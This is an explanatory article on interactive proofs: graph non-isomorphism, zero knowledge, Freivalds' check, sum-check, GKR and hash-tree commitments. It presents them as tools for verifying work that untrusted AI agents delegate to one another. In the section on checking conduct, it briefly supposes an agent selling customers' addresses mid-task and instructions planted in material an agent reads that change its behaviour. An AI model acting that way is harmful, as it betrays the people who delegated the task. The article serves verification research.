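# Interactive proofs and their use for checking autonomous agents

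## What is an interactive proof?

An interactive proof is a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted party convinces a weaker party that a claim is true. The weaker party asks questions, partly at random, and checks the answers. If the claim is false, any way of answering has only a small probability of passing the checks, which the protocol's designer can calculate in advance. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, introduced the idea in 1985. Cryptographers soon adopted it, and AI safety researchers now study it as a way to check AI models and the agents built on them.

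An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks for someone, often by handing parts of them to other agents. Suppose a firm's scheduling agent, a small model on cheap hardware, asks a much stronger agent owned by another company for the shortest route through 200 delivery stops. The stronger agent returns a route and states that no shorter one exists. The scheduling agent can easily confirm that the route visits every stop and add up its length. But to confirm that no shorter route exists, it would apparently have to repeat the search, which it handed over because it could not do it.

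*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for agents that delegate to one another, sorts the ways of verifying delegated work into four kinds: direct inspection of the outcome, audits by a trusted third party, cryptographic proofs, and consensus among several agents. Inspection takes too much work in the routing case. An audit needs someone both owners trust, and several agents can agree on the same mistake. A good track record doesn't verify a particular result either. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, Paradise (2026) distinguishes a model's average accuracy from the trust one can place in a single output. A model may be right on 99% of inputs, but the user still can't tell whether a given answer is among the 1% that are wrong.

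### Prover, verifier and the two guarantees

Mathematicians usually think of a proof as a text. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class". A writer has to answer every possible question in advance, while a lecturer only has to answer the questions the audience asks. This is much less work, and the audience can choose questions that probe the weak points.

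In their model the lecturer is the *prover*, which tries to convince the *verifier* of a claim. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. The verifier follows the protocol faithfully, can toss coins, and must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. The two exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

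Two conditions make such an exchange a proof:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does. The *soundness error* is the largest probability with which a cheating prover can succeed.

These probabilities are taken only over the verifier's coin tosses. Soundness holds for each false claim separately and against every prover, including one designed by someone who has studied the verifier's program. This is a far stronger guarantee than an accuracy figure, which averages over inputs and which an adversary can defeat by choosing which inputs to get wrong. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff point out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989) that the verifier need not trust the machine it talks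 to or know that machine's program, and has to trust only the randomness of its own coins.

The error threshold of one third is a convention. It is too high for practical use, but the verifier can reduce the error by running the protocol $k$ times with fresh coins and taking the majority result. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value, limits the chance of a wrong majority to $e^{-k/18}$, so 250 runs bring it below one in a million. Many protocols need fewer runs because their honest prover never fails. The verifier can then reject at the first failure, so a cheating prover must pass every run. This reduces the error to $(1/3)^k$, which is below one in a million after 13 runs.

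### Proving that two graphs are different

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives the standard example. A graph is a set of vertices (points) with edges (lines) between some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. A ring of six vertices, $G_0$, and a pair of separate triangles, $G_1$, each have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has two neighbours, so these counts do not tell the graphs apart. But the graphs are not isomorphic, because the ring connects all six of its vertices and no edge joins the two triangles.

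To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover sends the renaming of the vertices, and the verifier checks it edge by edge. Proving that they are not isomorphic looks much harder, because the claim is about every possible renaming. There are 720 renamings for six vertices and more than two billion billion for twenty. No one knows a general polynomial-size certificate of non-isomorphism (Drecun, 2026, *An algorithmic construction of Nullstellensatz certificates for graph automorphism groups*). Similarly, it is easy to show the delivery route but hard to write down a proof that no shorter one exists.

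Conversation gets round the difficulty. One round goes as follows.

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks $G_0$ or $G_1$ accordingly.
2. It renames the vertices of that graph at random and sends the resulting graph $H$ to the prover.
3. The prover replies 0 or 1, according to which graph it takes $H$ to come from.
4. The verifier compares the reply with its coin and rejects if they differ.

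If the two graphs are not isomorphic, $H$ is isomorphic to exactly one of them. A powerful prover can find out which, so it always answers correctly, which gives the protocol perfect completeness.

Now suppose the claim is false because $G_1$ is also a ring of six, with its vertices in another order. The 720 renamings of such a ring produce 60 different labelled rings, each equally often, and these are the same 60 whichever graph the verifier started from. Given $H$, the coin is therefore still heads with probability exactly one half, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess. The prover passes all $k$ rounds with probability $1/2^k$, which for $k = 20$ is 1 in 1,048,576.

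The verifier only tosses coins, shuffles graphs and compares the replies with its tosses. It never tests whether two graphs are isomorphic, and it becomes confident that the graphs differ without learning why. Goldreich and colleagues fit the proof into two messages, one containing all the shuffled graphs and the other all the replies. The error stays at $1/2^k$ because the coin tosses are independent.

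The coin must be secret because a prover that saw it could repeat it back and pass with any pair of graphs. Picking the graphs in a fixed order would also fail, since the prover could learn the order. More generally, if the verifier tosses no coins, interactive proofs cover only the class NP, the problems in which every true claim has a short certificate that a verifier can check alone. This is because a prover that can predict every question can write out the entire conversation beforehand and send it as one document. The small chance of error is also unavoidable, because proof systems that never accept a false claim cover no more than NP.

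Interaction matters because the verifier has to choose its questions after the prover has made its claim. If the prover wrote down twenty replies before the verifier tossed its coins, even an honest prover would match the tosses only about once in a million attempts. The protocol convinces only the party that tossed the coins, which matters for anyone who keeps records of agents. A transcript proves nothing to a third party, because anyone who makes up both the coin tosses and the replies can produce a flawless transcript even for two identical graphs.

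László Babai presented a different version at the same 1985 conference, in which the prover, Merlin, sees all the coin tosses of the verifier, Arthur. The shuffling protocol fails under that rule. But Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed, as Goldwasser and colleagues report, that every problem with a secret-coin proof also has a proof with visible coins. So interactive proofs in general don't need secret coins, but the prover must not be able to predict the tosses in advance. With unpredictable coins, a verifier can check any claim that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

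This protocol is the cleanest demonstration of the mechanism, but it is less valuable as a tool because existing software can handle most graphs that people meet in practice. Drecun, for example, has a program that produces checkable certificates about the symmetries of graphs with hundreds of vertices. Telling graphs apart is still hard in the worst case. The method in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) has the best proven bound for general graphs, and that bound grows faster than any polynomial.

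Completeness guarantees only that some capable prover can succeed, and a given AI agent may not be that prover. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on large language models as provers in 100 test cases from 15 problems. The claim to be proved was true in every case. On the 40 cases that required several rounds of interaction, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 21 on average, and those running GPT-5.6-Terra in about 9. In one analysis of the failures, Sol had found the right method in eight of the cases it failed. A rejection therefore shows that the prover failed to convince the verifier on that occasion, but it is weaker evidence that the claim is false. A system that punished agents for every rejection would punish some honest ones.

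### Zero knowledge

A company may want to prove something about its model without publishing the model. An interactive proof is *zero knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except that the claim is true. "Learns nothing" is hard to define precisely, and Goldwasser and colleagues explained their definition with the example of a reporter deciding whether to telephone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could type out the same conversations that the call might produce, with the same probabilities, without making the call, the reporter would learn nothing by calling.

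The formal counterpart of the typewriter is a program called a *simulator*. A proof is zero knowledge if, for every efficient verifier, there is an efficient simulator that receives only the true claim and produces conversations that no efficient test can tell from real ones. This must hold even for verifiers that break the rules to extract information. The verifier therefore can't compute anything after talking to the prover that it couldn't have computed without the prover.

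A second protocol from Goldreich and colleagues illustrates the use of a simulator. The prover knows a renaming that turns $G_0$ into $G_1$ and wants to prove that one exists without revealing the renaming. In each round, it sends a fresh random shuffle $H$ of $G_1$. The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for a renaming that links $H$ to $G_0$ or one that links $H$ to $G_1$, and the prover supplies it. If $G_0$ and $G_1$ were not isomorphic, $H$ could match at most one of them, so a cheating prover would fail each round with probability at least one half.

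The simulator does not have the secret renaming. It guesses which graph the verifier will ask about, shuffles that graph, and gives the result to the verifier's program. If the guess is right, it keeps the round; otherwise it discards it and tries again. This takes two attempts per round on average, and the rounds it keeps have exactly the same distribution as real ones. Anybody can therefore forge the conversation, but a live one is still convincing because the prover must send $H$ before it learns the question and cannot discard failed rounds.

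The earlier protocol for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic fails this test. A dishonest verifier could send a third graph, obtained elsewhere, and use the prover to find out which of the two graphs it is isomorphic to. Goldreich and colleagues fix this by making the verifier first show that it built $H$ from one of the two graphs.

### Commitments, arguments and oracles

Because the prover sends $H$ before seeing the question, it cannot change $H$ to suit the question. A *commitment* extends this to data of any kind. It is a short value that binds its sender to data the sender can later reveal or prove things about. It works like a sealed envelope. The sender cannot change the contents afterwards and, in schemes that also protect privacy, the receiver cannot read them until the sender opens it. Goldreich and colleagues showed that any scheme for committing to a single secret bit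 is enough to give every claim in NP a zero-knowledge proof, and that such schemes can be built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

Short commitments have an unavoidable weakness. There are far more possible files than there are values of, say, 256 bits, so some files must share a value, and a sender with unlimited computing power could find two of them and swap one for the other. A protocol that relies on such a commitment is therefore sound only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers call it an *argument* and reserve "proof" for protocols in which any prover, however powerful, can cheat only by luck. The SNARKs now in use, short certificates that a verifier checks without any conversation, are arguments. This is acceptable for most purposes, but unlike the shuffled-graph protocol, SNARKs depend on a mathematical assumption that a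 better algorithm or a new kind of computer could overturn.

An *oracle* is a source of answers that a party can query but not inspect. In complexity theory it is usually an imaginary black box. For example, the honest prover in the graph protocol could be an ordinary computer with access to an oracle for graph isomorphism. In work on AI, the oracle may be a human judge, a laboratory test or the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that earlier results on single-prover proofs do not carry over to computations that query an oracle. This is one reason for the interest in debate, in which two competing provers argue before a weak verifier.

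### Three claims about an agent

"Checking an agent" can mean at least three things, and a proof of one is easily mistaken for a proof of another.

A proof can show that a stated computation was carried out, for example that a named routing program produced a particular route from a particular list of stops. The program could still be bad, or the list wrong. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which studies how to verify chains of agents by replaying their steps, describes a case where nobody can replay one agent's step. If the next agent passes its own replay, that confirms only that it computed faithfully on an input that might be made up. The same doubt applies to every later agent in the chain.

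One may instead want to know that the answer is correct, which here means that no shorter route exists. Paradise writes this claim as $f_\theta(x) = f^*(x)$, where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output on the input $x$ and $f^*$ is the function that gives the true answer. Even a lucky guess would satisfy the claim, because it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its output. But the claim does require a definition of $f^*$. There is one for the shortest route, but not for a sensible marketing plan, unless somebody agrees to let a human judge decide, in which case the check depends on an oracle.

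The remaining claim is that the agent's conduct was acceptable. An agent could find the shortest possible route and give a flawless proof that it is the shortest, but also have sold the list of customers' addresses while doing the job. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a system in which the software that runs an agent signs each output, so that investigators can later establish which operator released it and whether the party that delegated the task had authorised that step. The signature cannot establish that the output was benign, because instructions planted in material the agent reads can change its behaviour after it has passed an authorisation check. To prove anything about conduct, someone first has to define "acceptable" as a precise condition on a record of what the agent did, and have some reason to believe that the record is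 complete.

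## How can a weak verifier check a large computation?

Checking a large computation can take far less work than carrying it out. The simplest example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 test for checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The test is directly relevant to AI because neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. For example, *VRMaaS* (2026) reports that matrix and tensor operations make up most of the computation in reward models, the networks developers use to score another model's answers.

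### Freivalds' check

Let $A$ and $B$ be matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. To find one entry of the product $AB$, a computer multiplies a row of $A$ by a column of $B$, number by number, and adds up the results. This takes $n$ multiplications for each of the $n^2$ entries, or $n^3$ altogether by the standard method. Suppose a prover returns a matrix $C$ and claims that $C = AB$. The verifier picks a random vector $x$, which is a list of $n$ numbers, and checks whether

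$$A(Bx) = Cx.$$

The placement of the brackets reduces the work. Because $Bx$ is a vector, the verifier only has to multiply a matrix by a vector three times, and each product takes $n^2$ multiplications. For $n = 4{,}096$, that makes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

A correct $C$ always passes. If $C$ is wrong, the difference $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry $D_{jk}$, and the verifier misses the error only if $Dx$ is zero. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short argument that this happens at most half the time, even when $x$ contains only random zeros and ones. With every other entry of $x$ fixed, changing $x_k$ from 0 to 1 changes the $j$-th entry of $Dx$ by $D_{jk}$, so at most one of the two choices can make that entry zero. If the verifier instead draws each entry of $x$ from $p$ possible values, at most one value of $x_k$ can make that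 entry zero, so the chance of missing the error is at most $1/p$. Here too, the prover must send its claim $C$ before it learns the random $x$.

The time saved depends on the shape of the matrices. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed the check with ten random vectors on three hardware platforms and found that the time it took, relative to the multiplication, fell in proportion to $1/n$. The check took relatively longer on faster chips, because they multiply large square matrices at close to their top speed but are limited by memory speed on the thin matrices that the check uses.

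*Maverick* (2026) points out that when a claim concerns a matrix times a single vector, Freivalds' check takes about as much computation as the original calculation. This is a problem for language models because a model that writes for one user produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each step consists largely of matrix-vector products. The check helps more when the model processes many tokens together, as when it reads a long prompt.

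### Why polynomials expose a false claim

*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) presents a variant of the check that needs only one random number $r$. The verifier uses the vector $x = (1, r, r^2, \dots, r^{n-1})$. Multiplying a row $(c_1, \dots, c_n)$ of $C$ by $x$ gives $c_1 + c_2 r + \dots + c_n r^{n-1}$, which is the value at $r$ of the polynomial whose coefficients are the row's entries. So the verifier is comparing polynomials at a random point, and most interactive proofs for large computations do this in more elaborate ways.

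The arithmetic usually takes place in a *finite field*. For a prime number $p$, the elements of the field are $0, 1, \dots, p-1$, and after every operation the computer divides the result by $p$ and keeps only the remainder. In the field of 101 elements, $60 \times 7$ is 16, because 420 leaves a remainder of 16. Division also works, except by zero. The numbers never grow beyond a fixed size, and there is no rounding.

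A nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots in a field. If two different polynomials have degree at most $d$, their difference is nonzero and also has degree at most $d$, so they agree on at most $d$ of the field's $p$ elements. Evaluating both at a random point therefore shows that they differ with probability at least $1 - d/p$. Suppose two offices want to know whether their copies of a million-character file are identical. They treat the characters as coefficients of a polynomial, and one office sends the other a random $r$ and the value of its polynomial at $r$ to compare with its own. If the files differ in even one character, the polynomials differ at almost every point of a large field. In a field of about $2^{61}$ elements, the two values match with probability below one in two trillion.

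The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. The *total degree* of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, so $x_1^2x_2 + x_3$ has total degree 3. If $g$ is a nonzero polynomial of total degree $d$ in $m$ variables, and $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are independent random elements of a finite set $S$ of field elements, then

$$\Pr[g(r_1, \dots, r_m) = 0] \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

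The number of variables does not appear in the bound, which makes a compact encoding possible. We can label each of $2^m$ numbers with a different string of $m$ bits. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most 1 in each of $m$ variables and takes the listed values at those labels. This polynomial is the *multilinear extension* of the list. For the list 3, 5 it is $3 + 2x$, which gives 3 at $x = 0$ and 5 at $x = 1$. A list of a million numbers needs 20 variables, so the total degree is at most 20, whereas the file comparison used a polynomial of degree 999,999.

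### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the protocol that makes the most use of this fact. A prover wants to convince a verifier of the value of

$$H = \sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_v \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \dots, x_v),$$

where $g$ is a polynomial over a finite field. The sum has $2^v$ terms, too many for the verifier to add up, but the verifier can work out $g$ at any single point. The protocol removes one variable per round until only one such value is left to check.

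Take $g = 2x_1x_2 + 3x_2x_3 + x_1$ over the field of 101 elements. Its values at the eight 0/1 inputs are 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the true sum is 14. An honest prover claims 14, and the exchange might go as follows.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open as $X$, adds up $g$ over the other two, and sends the result, $8X + 3$. The verifier evaluates it at 0 and at 1, gets $3 + 11 = 14$ as claimed, and sends back a random field element, say 5. The prover must now show that the sum with $x_1 = 5$ is $8 \cdot 5 + 3 = 43$.
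2. The prover leaves the second variable open and sends $23X + 10$. The verifier checks that $10 + 33 = 43$ and picks 20. The new claim is $23 \cdot 20 + 10 = 470$, which is 66 in this field.
3. The prover sends $60X + 3$. The verifier checks that $3 + 63 = 66$ and picks 7, which gives $60 \cdot 7 + 3 = 423$, or 19.
4. The verifier computes $g(5, 20, 7) = 625$ for itself. This is also 19, so it accepts.

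Now suppose the prover claims 15. If it sends $8X + 3$, the verifier rejects at once, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 14. It has to send a different polynomial of degree 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, such as $9X + 3$. The table shows what happens to this prover under the same random choices.

| Round | Honest message | False message | Random choice | True value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
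| 1 | $8X + 3$ | $9X + 3$ | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| 2 | $23X + 10$ | $28X + 10$ | 20 | 66 | 65 |
| 3 | $60X + 3$ | $59X + 3$ | 7 | 19 | 12 |

Each false message passes the check on its two values, since $10 + 38 = 48$ and $3 + 62 = 65$. But the prover finally has to claim that $g(5, 20, 7)$ is 12, and the verifier rejects because it computes 19.

The prover could have escaped detection if the verifier's first choice had been 0, where $9X + 3$ and $8X + 3$ have the same value. The remaining claim would then have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from there on. Any false message has at most one such point, because two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at no more than one point. The prover therefore escapes in any given round with probability at most $1/101$. Over three rounds the error is at most $3/101$, just under 3%. In a field of about $2^{61}$ elements, it is at most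 $3/2^{61}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$.

For $v$ variables and degree at most $d$ in each, the general bound is $vd/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of elements in the field. The protocol is much more elaborate than a sum of eight terms needs, but with 60 variables the sum has more than a billion billion terms. If the polynomial has degree 1 in each variable, the verifier reads only 120 numbers from the prover's messages and evaluates $g$ once. The verifier sends only random numbers, so the Fiat–Shamir transform can replace its messages with the outputs of a hash function.

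Sum-check also improves on Freivalds' check when the verifier doesn't need the product matrix itself. Write $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde C$ for the multilinear extensions of the three matrices, with row and column numbers in binary. If $C = AB$, then

$$\tilde C(u, w) = \sum_k \tilde A(u, k)\,\tilde B(k, w),$$

where $k$ runs over all binary labels. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the sum-check protocol proves one value of $\tilde C$ in 12 rounds of three numbers each. Freivalds' verifier would have to receive all 16.8 million entries of $C$. Thaler shows that the prover needs only about $n^2$ further steps once it has multiplied the matrices, by whatever method it likes. This helps when the product is only an intermediate result, as it usually is inside a neural network.

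### From logical formulas to IP = PSPACE

Lund and his colleagues wanted to prove statements of logic, which they translated into polynomials. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. "$y$ and $z$" becomes $yz$, "not $y$" becomes $1 - y$, and "$y$ or $z$" becomes $y + z - yz$. The formula "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and not $x_3$" turns into

$$(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)(1 - x_3).$$

At 0/1 inputs, the polynomial is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Its sum over all 0/1 inputs is therefore the number of assignments that make the formula true, which here is three. The polynomial also has values at inputs such as 5 or 20, where the formula is undefined, and sum-check needs those values. The translation requires the formula itself, so the method fails when part of a computation is an oracle.

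A prover can use sum-check to show that the count is zero, meaning that no assignment makes the formula true. The claim that no shorter delivery route exists has this form. The formula's variables describe a route, and the formula is true when that route visits every stop and is shorter than the proposed one. The field must have more elements than there are assignments, so that a positive count cannot leave a remainder of zero. The scheduling agent could then check the claim in time polynomial in the length of the formula.

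Adi Shamir extended the method to formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every $x$ there is a $y$ such that for every $z$ …". These formulas can express any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Shamir thus proved that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

A verifier with little time can check the answer to any question that a computer with limited memory but practically unlimited time could settle. One example is a board game in which the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the board. A computer can decide whether the first player can force a win by trying every line of play in turn and reusing the same memory. This may take exponentially long, but a prover that knows the answer can convince a verifier that could never try every line itself. The theorem also limits interactive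 proofs of this kind to problems in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work through every possible exchange and calculate the best prover's chance of success.

Most of the work falls on the prover. If a computation uses $s$ bits of memory, the original prover needs time at least on the order of $2^{s \log s}$. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* that this blow-up makes these proofs completely impractical. Even a problem that needs only logarithmic memory, and that an ordinary program solves quickly, can require prover time that grows like $n^{\log n}$. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is about $10^{30}$ steps. In the delivery route example, if eight bits name each of the 200 stops in order, the formula has 1,600 variables and the prover's sum has $2^{1600}$ terms.

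### The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol

The routing company would in practice run ordinary route-planning software, and its customer might be content with a proof that the software ran correctly. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives a protocol for proving such claims, first presented in 2008 and now called GKR. It was the first general *doubly-efficient* proof, meaning that the honest prover's time is at most polynomial in the time of the computation, and the verifier does far less work than running the computation would take. Soundness still holds against cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

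The two parties first write the computation as an *arithmetic circuit*, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates form layers, with the output in layer 0 and the input in layer $d$, and each gate takes its two numbers from the next layer down. Let $W_i(a)$ be the value of gate $a$ in layer $i$. The function $\mathrm{add}_i(a,b,c)$ is 1 if gate $a$ adds the values of gates $b$ and $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{mult}_i$ does the same for multiplication. With tildes for multilinear extensions, each layer depends on the next through a sum:

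$$\tilde W_i(z) = \sum_{b,c} \Big[\widetilde{\mathrm{add}}_i(z,b,c)\big(\tilde W_{i+1}(b) + \tilde W_{i+1}(c)\big) + \widetilde{\mathrm{mult}}_i(z,b,c)\,\tilde W_{i+1}(b)\,\tilde W_{i+1}(c)\Big].$$

When $z$ is the label of an actual gate, every term is zero except the one for the two gates that feed that gate. The protocol then works down from the output.

1. The prover sends the claimed output. The verifier picks a random point $z$ and works out what $\tilde W_0(z)$ must be if the claim is true.
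2. The two run sum-check on the formula above. At the end, the verifier needs the wiring polynomials at a random point, which it computes itself, and the values of $\tilde W_1$ at two random points, which it can't compute because it never evaluated that layer.
3. The prover supplies the two values. Checking both separately would double the number of claims at every layer, so the verifier merges them. It draws a line through the two points, and the prover sends the polynomial that $\tilde W_1$ forms along this line. The verifier checks that it matches the two values and picks a random point on the line.
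4. One claim remains, about $\tilde W_1$ at one point. The parties repeat the procedure for layer 1, then for layer 2, and so on down to the input, where the verifier knows all the numbers and evaluates the last polynomial itself.

In GKR, the verifier looks at a random point of each layer's multilinear extension. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a single wrong gate changes that polynomial at almost every point. Thaler warns against the common misreading that the verifier checks one gate per layer. Such a verifier would usually miss one wrong gate in a layer of a million.

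For a circuit with $S$ gates, $d$ layers, $n$ inputs and regular wiring, the verifier runs in time of order $n + d \log S$, and the parties exchange about $d \log S$ field elements. The soundness error is of order $d \log S / |\mathbb{F}|$. For a trillion gates in 100 layers, $d \log S$ is about 4,000, so if the circuit had a million inputs, the verifier would spend most of its time reading them.

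Thaler estimates that the prover at first needed about $S^4$ steps for a circuit with $S$ gates, or $10^{48}$ steps for a trillion gates. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to order $S \log S$, and later work reduced it to order $S$, a constant factor more than the number of steps needed to run the circuit. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) reports that a parallel implementation made the prover 40 to 100 times faster.

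### What remains expensive to verify

The verifier's work grows with the depth of the circuit, so GKR saves little on a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before. This is less of a problem with language models. A model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 passes in sequence, but the verifier has the finished text and, if the model chooses tokens by a fixed rule, can check the passes side by side as separate claims. Route-planning software that searches through millions of possibilities, each depending on earlier ones, leaves no such record of its steps unless the prover supplies one.

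The verifier also has to read the whole input. For a neural network, the input includes the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and there may be hundreds of billions of them. A network that uses all its weights for every token does roughly one multiplication per weight to produce a token, so checking a single token this way takes about as much work as computing it. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the network uses each weight 1,000 times, but the verifier still reads the weights only once. If the provider keeps the weights secret, the verifier cannot read them and has to rely on a commitment to them.

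Irregular wiring can slow the verifier, which must evaluate the wiring polynomials at random points. This is quick for matrix multiplication and other repetitive circuits, but for an arbitrary circuit it may take as long as running the circuit. Because the wiring does not depend on the input, the verifier can do part of this work in advance and reuse it for many inputs. If a computation applies the same circuit to many pieces of data, the preparation takes no more work than it would for a single copy.

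Finally, the arithmetic of neural networks doesn't match field arithmetic well. Even taking the larger of two numbers needs many gates, because the circuit first has to split the numbers into bits. Neural networks also run on floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. A common remedy is to convert the weights and inputs to whole numbers before running the network. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a case where this fails because an untrusted processor also computes exponentials. It instead uses a version of Freivalds' check that uses normally distributed random numbers and tolerates small errors.

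Proofs over finite fields cover a rounded version of the computation and give no direct guarantee about the exact result. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapts GKR so that both the prover and the verifier can round. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within a distance $\Delta_0$ of the exact result, and rejects with high probability if the output is more than a larger distance $\Delta$ away. There is no guarantee for outputs between the two distances.

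The hard part is that a nonzero polynomial can be very small at a random point, so a cheating prover could shrink its error a little in each round until it looks like rounding error. Das and colleagues set the tolerances by working backwards from the input layer, so that a large error in the output stays detectable at every layer down to the input, except with small probability. Their bound on the number of digits the parties need grows roughly in proportion to the depth, which could be a burden for deep networks.

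### Later doubly-efficient proofs

GKR covers shallow circuits and computations that need only logarithmic memory. Later protocols cover other kinds of computation, and *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) lists two: polynomial-time computations whose memory stays below a certain polynomial bound, and problems that amount to checking many small conditions, each involving only a few parts of the input.

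In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum published a protocol for checking long computations that use bounded memory. The prover sends snapshots of the computer's memory, taken at regular intervals, which divide the computation into many short ones. For each short computation, the prover claims that the computer gets from one snapshot to the next. If the final result is false, at least one claim is false, but there may be only one, and a verifier that samples a few claims would probably miss it. The protocol therefore has to spread the error to many claims before the verifier samples them.

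Chen and colleagues found a simpler way to do this. They arrange the snapshots of many computations in a table, one computation per row, and the prover sends checksums of the columns before the checking starts. If the checksums are far from those of the true table, many of the true table's rows already fail to match them. If they are close, they commit the prover to one particular table, which must contain a false step somewhere. The protocol then runs recursively on the shorter steps to get another condition that this table fails. In both cases, the true table violates the combined conditions in many rows, so checking a random sample of rows is enough to expose the false claim.

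Newer protocols let a verifier check longer computations while its own running time stays polynomial in the input length $n$. The 2016 protocol allowed computations with running times up to $n^{(\log n)^\delta}$ for some small constant $\delta$. Bonnie Berger and three colleagues raised the limit to $n^{\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n}}$ in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025), and Chen and colleagues raised it to $n^{\log n}$.

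At $n = 1{,}000$ the new limit is again about $10^{30}$ steps, more than any real prover could perform, so the higher limit matters mainly to theory. The simpler construction may be more useful. For a computation of $T$ steps with $s$ bits of memory, it gives a prover that runs in time polynomial in $T$ and a verifier that runs in time polynomial in $s$ and $2^{\sqrt{\log T}}$. If $T$ is $2^{100}$, then $2^{\sqrt{\log T}}$ is only 1,024, although the verifier's running time may be many times larger. It is still unknown whether every computation with polynomial memory has a doubly-efficient proof, however long it runs.

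## How does an interactive proof become a short certificate?

The routing company may have a thousand customers who want to check the same claim, and an auditor may want to check it again next year. With an interactive proof, the company has to run the protocol separately with each of them, because a transcript convinces only the party that tossed the coins. It also has to keep the prover running for as long as anyone might want to check. The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol (GKR) can need thousands of rounds for a large circuit, and 4,000 rounds at 50 milliseconds each take more than three minutes, however little the verifier computes.

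Cryptographers remove the conversation by turning the prover's answers into one long written proof, binding the prover to it with a short commitment, and using a hash function to choose the questions.

### Proofs that a verifier reads in only a few places

A *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) is a written proof that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. An ordinary record of a computation can't be checked this way, because if one step in a million is wrong, a verifier that reads ten random steps misses the error 99.999% of the time.

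The prover can use the sum-check protocol to produce a better kind of record. In the earlier example, with three variables over the field of 101 elements, it could write down a table of its replies to every possible sequence of random choices. The table would contain one polynomial for the first round, 101 for the second and 10,201 for the third. The verifier makes its random choices, reads the three corresponding polynomials, and evaluates $g$ itself. Any such table fixes the prover's strategy in the protocol, so a table for a false claim still passes with probability at most $3/101$.

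These tables become too long to use. With 60 variables and a field of $2^{61}$ elements, the table would have more than $2^{3500}$ entries. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, gives proofs of polynomial length for every true claim in NP. The verifier reads a fixed number of bits, however long the claim is. It always accepts a correct proof, and it rejects any attempted proof of a false claim with probability above one half. The construction encodes an ordinary certificate with polynomials, so that one wrong step causes errors in a large share of the proof. The verifier also tests that the proof is close to a valid encoding.

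Most practical systems use a more flexible version, the *interactive oracle proof*, in which the prover sends several long messages and the verifier reads a few places in each. This makes the prover much faster.

### Committing to the proof with a hash tree

The written proof is usually longer than the computation it describes, so sending all of it would not give a short certificate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the verifier just asked the prover for the entries it wants, a cheating prover could make its second answer depend on the first question. The prover therefore has to fix the whole proof before it sees any question.

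Joe Kilian did this in 1992 with a *hash tree*, which Ralph Merkle invented. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, here 32 bytes, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same value. The prover hashes every entry of the proof, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value is left. This value, the *root*, is a commitment to the entire proof.

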